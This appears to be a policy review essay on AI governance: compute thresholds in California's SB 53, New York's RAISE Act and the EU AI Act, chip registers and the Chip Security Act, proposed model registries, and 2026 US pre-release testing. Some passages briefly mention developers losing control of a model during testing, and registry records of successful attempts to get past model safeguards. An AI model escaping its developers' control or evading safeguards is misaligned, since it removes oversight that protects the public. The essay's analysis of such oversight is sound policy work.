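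After the federal government dropped its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, US states took it up. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold to define a frontier model and includes later fine-tuning in the total.

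SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to Georgetown's Massive Data Institute, it was the first American statute aimed explicitly at catastrophic risk from advanced models. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

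*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the state bills with the EU Act and finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. It suggests that these laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal law, which might then override them.

### The objection from algorithmic progress

Critics of compute thresholds say that a fixed number loses its meaning as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing too fast to support a rule. Small recent models outperform much larger old ones, and developers can improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason,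 neither of which adds to its training compute.

The comparison of small and large models is weaker than it looks, because a model's size doesn't determine its training compute. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, was trained on 366 billion tokens, using 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has less than a twentieth of the parameters but was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much. A compute threshold would have ranked them correctly. The point about tools and reasoning time is harder to answer.

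Better estimates of algorithmic progress have since strengthened Hooker's case. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held for the three years after Biden signed the order, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³, which is far below even the European threshold. The sixfold figure is an average, and some improvements may only help very large training runs, so a small developer might not get the full benefit. Even at threefold a year, matching the 2023 capability after three years would take 1/27 of the compute.

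Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If he counts fine-tuning as California's SB 53 does, those models are not "frontier models" under that law. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders would have wrongly placed some of them above the threshold.

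Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had answered the general objection in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that regulators should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. They want regulators to use a threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, then run evaluations to find which of those are dangerous. They also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

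Treating the threshold as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute does not measure risk, because a filter can be useful without measuring risk directly. It is a weaker answer to Kaplan's evidence. A filter can catch too many models and still work, but it must not miss the leading ones, and the 10²⁶ threshold now misses some of them. The European rule handles this better because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. SB 53 provides no such power, so California's legislature would have to amend the definition to cover such a model.

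Updating the threshold is also harder than it sounds, because a regulator has to decide what it is for. If the aim is to catch every model that could help someone make a weapon, the threshold should fall each year as that capability takes less compute. If the aim is to catch only the most advanced models, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the threshold should follow the compute of the leading models, which could mean raising it. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported before enforcement began that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Some delay is understandable, since developers need to know in advance which rules will apply to them.

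JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that as training becomes more efficient, FLOP thresholds may stop serving the purpose regulators set them for. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* proposes more transparency and a search for new technical bottlenecks that regulators could monitor instead of training compute.

The Trump administration has gone furthest in this direction. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model" based on its ability in cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the government decides this through classified benchmarks. This comes closer to measuring danger than a compute threshold does, and developers can't avoid it by training more efficiently. But the government can run the benchmarks only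 once a model exists, and they provide little information about dangers outside cybersecurity. Outsiders also can't check where the threshold is, because the benchmarks are classified, whereas anyone who knows a model's parameter count and number of training tokens can estimate its training compute by multiplying the two together and then by six.

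## Registers of chips and models, and what the authors expected

Limits on fast chips and large training runs only work if the government knows who has the chips and who is training the models. In 2024 the US government knew little about either. The think tank CNAS (2024) pointed out that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials could reliably tell who held an AI chip after export, so the controls applied regardless of the buyer. That year, Cheng and McKernon's group studied two remedies, chip registration and a model registry. Chip registration is a duty to report who makes, holds and transfers high-end AI chips.

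### Registering chips

Cheng's study of chip registration, which Convergence Analysis published in April 2024, considers three possible parts:

- **Registration at manufacture.** The companies that sell high-end chips would register them with BIS.
- **Transfer reporting.** When a chip changed hands, the parties would report it.
- **On-chip security features.** Hardware in the chip itself would help BIS enforce the other two.

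Cheng thought registration at manufacture would be cheap because BIS would need to deal with only two or three companies. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, and most other designers kept their chips and sold access to them through the cloud. This makes export controls easier to enforce, but Cheng also wanted the register to show how much computing power key organisations have. A register of vendors would miss chips that a company designs for its own use, as Google does.

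For transfers, Cheng's main precedent is the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on military goods. They require American arms manufacturers to register with the State Department even if they export nothing, and American organisations to report certain transfers. Cheng found no precedent for making two foreign organisations report their dealings with each other to the US government. The US could do it by expanding the foreign direct product rule and threatening to bar American suppliers from selling to anyone who refused. Cheng expected substantial pushback from allies worried about American overreach and surveillance.

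The precedent is a little better than Cheng suggests, because foreign buyers of American weapons already need State Department approval to pass them on. But governments that accept this rule for missiles may not accept it for computer parts that ordinary companies buy by the thousand. They might be more willing to accept a shared register. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which cites Cheng, proposes that the US and its allies jointly set one up, give each advanced chip a unique ID and track it from the factory to its destruction.

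A register would reveal smuggling when its records didn't match the chips inspectors found. If a distributor in Malaysia reported selling 10,000 chips to a local data centre and inspectors found only 6,000 there, they would know from the register who had to explain the other 4,000. Smugglers would also struggle to introduce unregistered chips because, as Sastry and colleagues note, hardly anyone could build a factory to make them. But if nobody visits the data centre, its owner can keep reporting chips that left months ago.

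BIS lacked the money for inspections. Cheng called the agency "severely underfunded" and pointed out that a president can order it to create a register but usually needs Congress to pay for one. This is hard to reconcile with Cheng's prediction that a global register would probably reduce smuggling immediately. In 2026, BIS still had trouble checking what companies told it. The new policy on H200 sales requires exporters to certify that their sales to China will not divert factory capacity from American customers, but IAPS found that BIS could not verify this without access to the factories' order books.

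Cheng responds to the worry about innovation by arguing that a register restricts nothing by itself, but concedes that it would make restrictions easier to impose later, including limits on an organisation's computing power. A company that opposes such limits therefore has good reason to oppose the register too. To address privacy concerns, Sastry and colleagues suggest tracking only certain chips, or only large quantities of them, which would leave out most individuals.

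### The Chip Security Act

Cheng expected the executive branch to act first, most likely through an executive order, and called registration "one of the next most likely enforcement mechanisms". Cheng thought gridlock made a law unlikely in the near future, though the 2024 elections might change this. Cheng also thought on-chip features were hard to build and probably easy to bypass, and did not expect the government to require them at that stage.

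Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration set up a register, but BIS added checks on chip sales in January 2025 through *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published in the Federal Register. That June, researchers were still asking BIS to require exporters to notify the government of advanced chip sales, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). In August 2026, *The Closing Window* (2026) was still urging governments to find out where existing stockpiles were.

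Congress has come closer with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The bill would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad, the kind of feature Cheng thought unlikely. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chip as options in the draft.

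The signal method, the toughest of the three, can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal cannot have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A slow reply proves little, because networks also cause delays. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer in its place.

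The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. If Foster's account is right, it resolves Cheng's doubt about whether companies could build such features, but not the doubt about whether smugglers could get around them. *The Closing Window* proposes chips that stop working unless they can verify their location, so a smuggler who switched off the tracker would be left with a chip that doesn't work.

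The bill may not lead to on-chip tracking at all. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the text the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also counts "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism and lets the Commerce Department choose which mechanism to require. The department would have a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman's main complaint is that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. This objection is sound and applies equally to a register that depends on audits.

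The Act is also narrower than what Cheng had in mind. It covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so the government would learn nothing from it about a data centre in Texas. But the department can't check whether a chip is in the right place without a record of where it should be, so the Act would probably create at least a partial register.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy then added to the pressure, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three bills the last approval they needed. The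 most important of them would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Negotiators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other bills in November, so the Act is probably in the package, but Congress had not released the text by 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If this year's bill includes the Act, Cheng will have been right that the US would turn to tracking chips but wrong about which branch of government would act. Whether the forecast about on-chip features comes true will depend on what the Commerce Department chooses.

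Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. That argument would still apply if BIS knew where every chip was, so better tracking would not settle whether the controls work.

### Model registries as a foundation

In their registries chapter for Convergence Analysis, Cheng and McKernon saw model registries as a foundation for later rules. Once a government has a list of models, they write, it can require safety tests before release, link incident reports to particular models and disable dangerous ones. They compare this to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses its drug registries to control medicines.

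The comparison with the FDA makes registries sound more powerful than they are. The FDA controls medicines mainly because companies can't sell a new drug without its approval, and a list alone wouldn't give it that power. The AI registries of 2024 were much weaker. In China, providers of algorithms that could sway public opinion had to file their name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems was mostly a contact directory.

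McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Cheng and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed something fuller in a paper for Convergence Analysis dated September 2024. Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public and check the entry twice a year. They would report:

- the model's size, and its training compute including fine-tuning;
- the amount and type of training data;
- a general description of the model's design and purpose;
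- how they protect the model and monitor it after release;
- the results of any safety or capability tests they had run.

They would also report the total speed of the clusters they used and name any cloud provider, but would not report where their data centres were. The registry would not require any particular test or set a standard that a model had to meet.

Compute plays a large part in deciding which models qualify. In the paper's example, a developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

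| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Training data | 10¹⁴ tokens |
| Active parameters | 10¹² |
| Training compute, for models in high-risk fields | 10²³ FLOP |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses as it runs, which in some designs are only a fraction of the total at any time. The high-risk fields are nuclear, chemical and biological hazards, cybersecurity, and self-replication or self-improvement. A model falls into this group if its developer trained it mainly on data from one of these fields, or if someone has shown that it makes dangerous work there easier.

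The conditions on data and size add only unusual models to those that reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model trained on 10¹⁴ tokens reaches 10²⁶ FLOP once it has about 170 billion parameters. The data condition therefore matters only for smaller models trained on at least that much text. A model with 10¹² active parameters reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

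The condition for high-risk fields has turned out to be the most useful. President Biden's order had a lower threshold only for biological data, and McKernon and colleagues extended it to the other fields. The Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 using fewer than 10²⁶ operations would fall outside California's definition, but this registry would include any that testers had shown to make cyberattacks easier. The condition's weakness is that it depends on testing, and McKernon and colleagues considered the capability tests of 2024 inadequate for deciding which models to include.

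The paper clearly explains the difference between FLOP and FLOP/s, which corrects one of the review's mistakes. However, it makes a new mistake by putting both the American and EU thresholds at around 10²⁶ and stating that no model had reached that level. The EU threshold is 10²⁵, and Llama 3.1 405B had already passed it.

A regulator could check the reported figures against one another. Multiplying active parameters by tokens and then by six gives a rough estimate of the compute for the main training run, and the regulator could ask a developer that reported far less to explain the difference. The check would catch only large discrepancies, because the paper allows errors of 10% in model size and compute and 5% in data, and it would miss a developer that understated all the figures consistently.

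### Secrets, costs and ageing thresholds

McKernon and colleagues would protect trade secrets partly by limiting what developers have to disclose. Developers would tick categories of data, such as text, images or genetic data, without saying where the data came from. They would describe a model's design in enough detail for an expert to tell it apart from similar models, but not enough to copy it. Only approved officials could read the entries. The public could only look up whether a model was registered.

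This lookup would also help enforce registration. McKernon and colleagues want to require businesses to check that any model they use is registered if it qualifies, much as banks must check who their customers are. Businesses that skipped the check could be fined. An unregistered model would then lose its business customers, which McKernon and colleagues consider a stronger incentive than fining the developer, though they recommend such fines too.

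They answer the objection about leaks least well. They know that governments lose data, citing the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, and this is one reason they would not collect detailed information about hardware. But they suggest that the registry ask for test results, including successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards, even though they warn that such results could show criminals how to misuse a model. Their only protection for these results is to keep the registry secure.

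They proposed keeping costs down by letting developers group similar models into families. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would just report its name. They also rejected the quarterly reports that BIS proposed in September 2024, which they thought would burden companies without producing much extra information about safety.

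The family rule slightly worsens the problem of thresholds becoming outdated. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight or nine months. They would require a new family after two years, by which time a model could match one that had once needed six to eight times as much compute. Until then, a developer could keep adding improved models to the old family by giving only a name, unless a test revealed the improvement. They accept that regulators would have to keep revising the thresholds, and hope that better capability tests will eventually replace them.

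Some developers will see any registry as a first step towards heavier regulation. McKernon and colleagues deny that it is meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive rules, and say governments should add rules only when evidence shows a need. But they also list licences, restrictions on who can use a model and mandatory off switches among the things a registry could make possible, so the suspicion is reasonable. Even so, a government that may one day need such powers is better off knowing which models exist.

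A more serious gap is that developers would have to register a model only before its public release. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model could cause harm earlier, for instance if its developers lost control of it during testing or someone stole it. They left out unreleased models because covering them would take much more government capacity. Biden's order, despite its faults, also covered planned training.

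### Assessment before release

Cheng and McKernon expected governments to require more safety assessments and regular monitoring reports for leading models as AI became more capable. This was a safe prediction for the EU because the AI Act already contained such duties. The US government at first did the opposite when President Trump revoked Biden's order and its reporting duty.

The US government returned to assessments in June 2026 without first building a public registry. Trump's executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic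 to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare's title calls this a de facto licensing system, which seems fair. A company that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models has a strong reason to cooperate with voluntary testing. Cheng and McKernon were right that the US would scrutinize leading models more closely, but they expected that scrutiny to be based on registries. Their review treated export controls as a way to keep chips from China, and they did not foresee that the Commerce Department would use the controls against an American company's models.

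McKernon and colleagues had advised against combining an early registry with licensing, because nobody yet knew which safety standards made sense. A registry would have had published criteria for which models it covered, whereas in early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).
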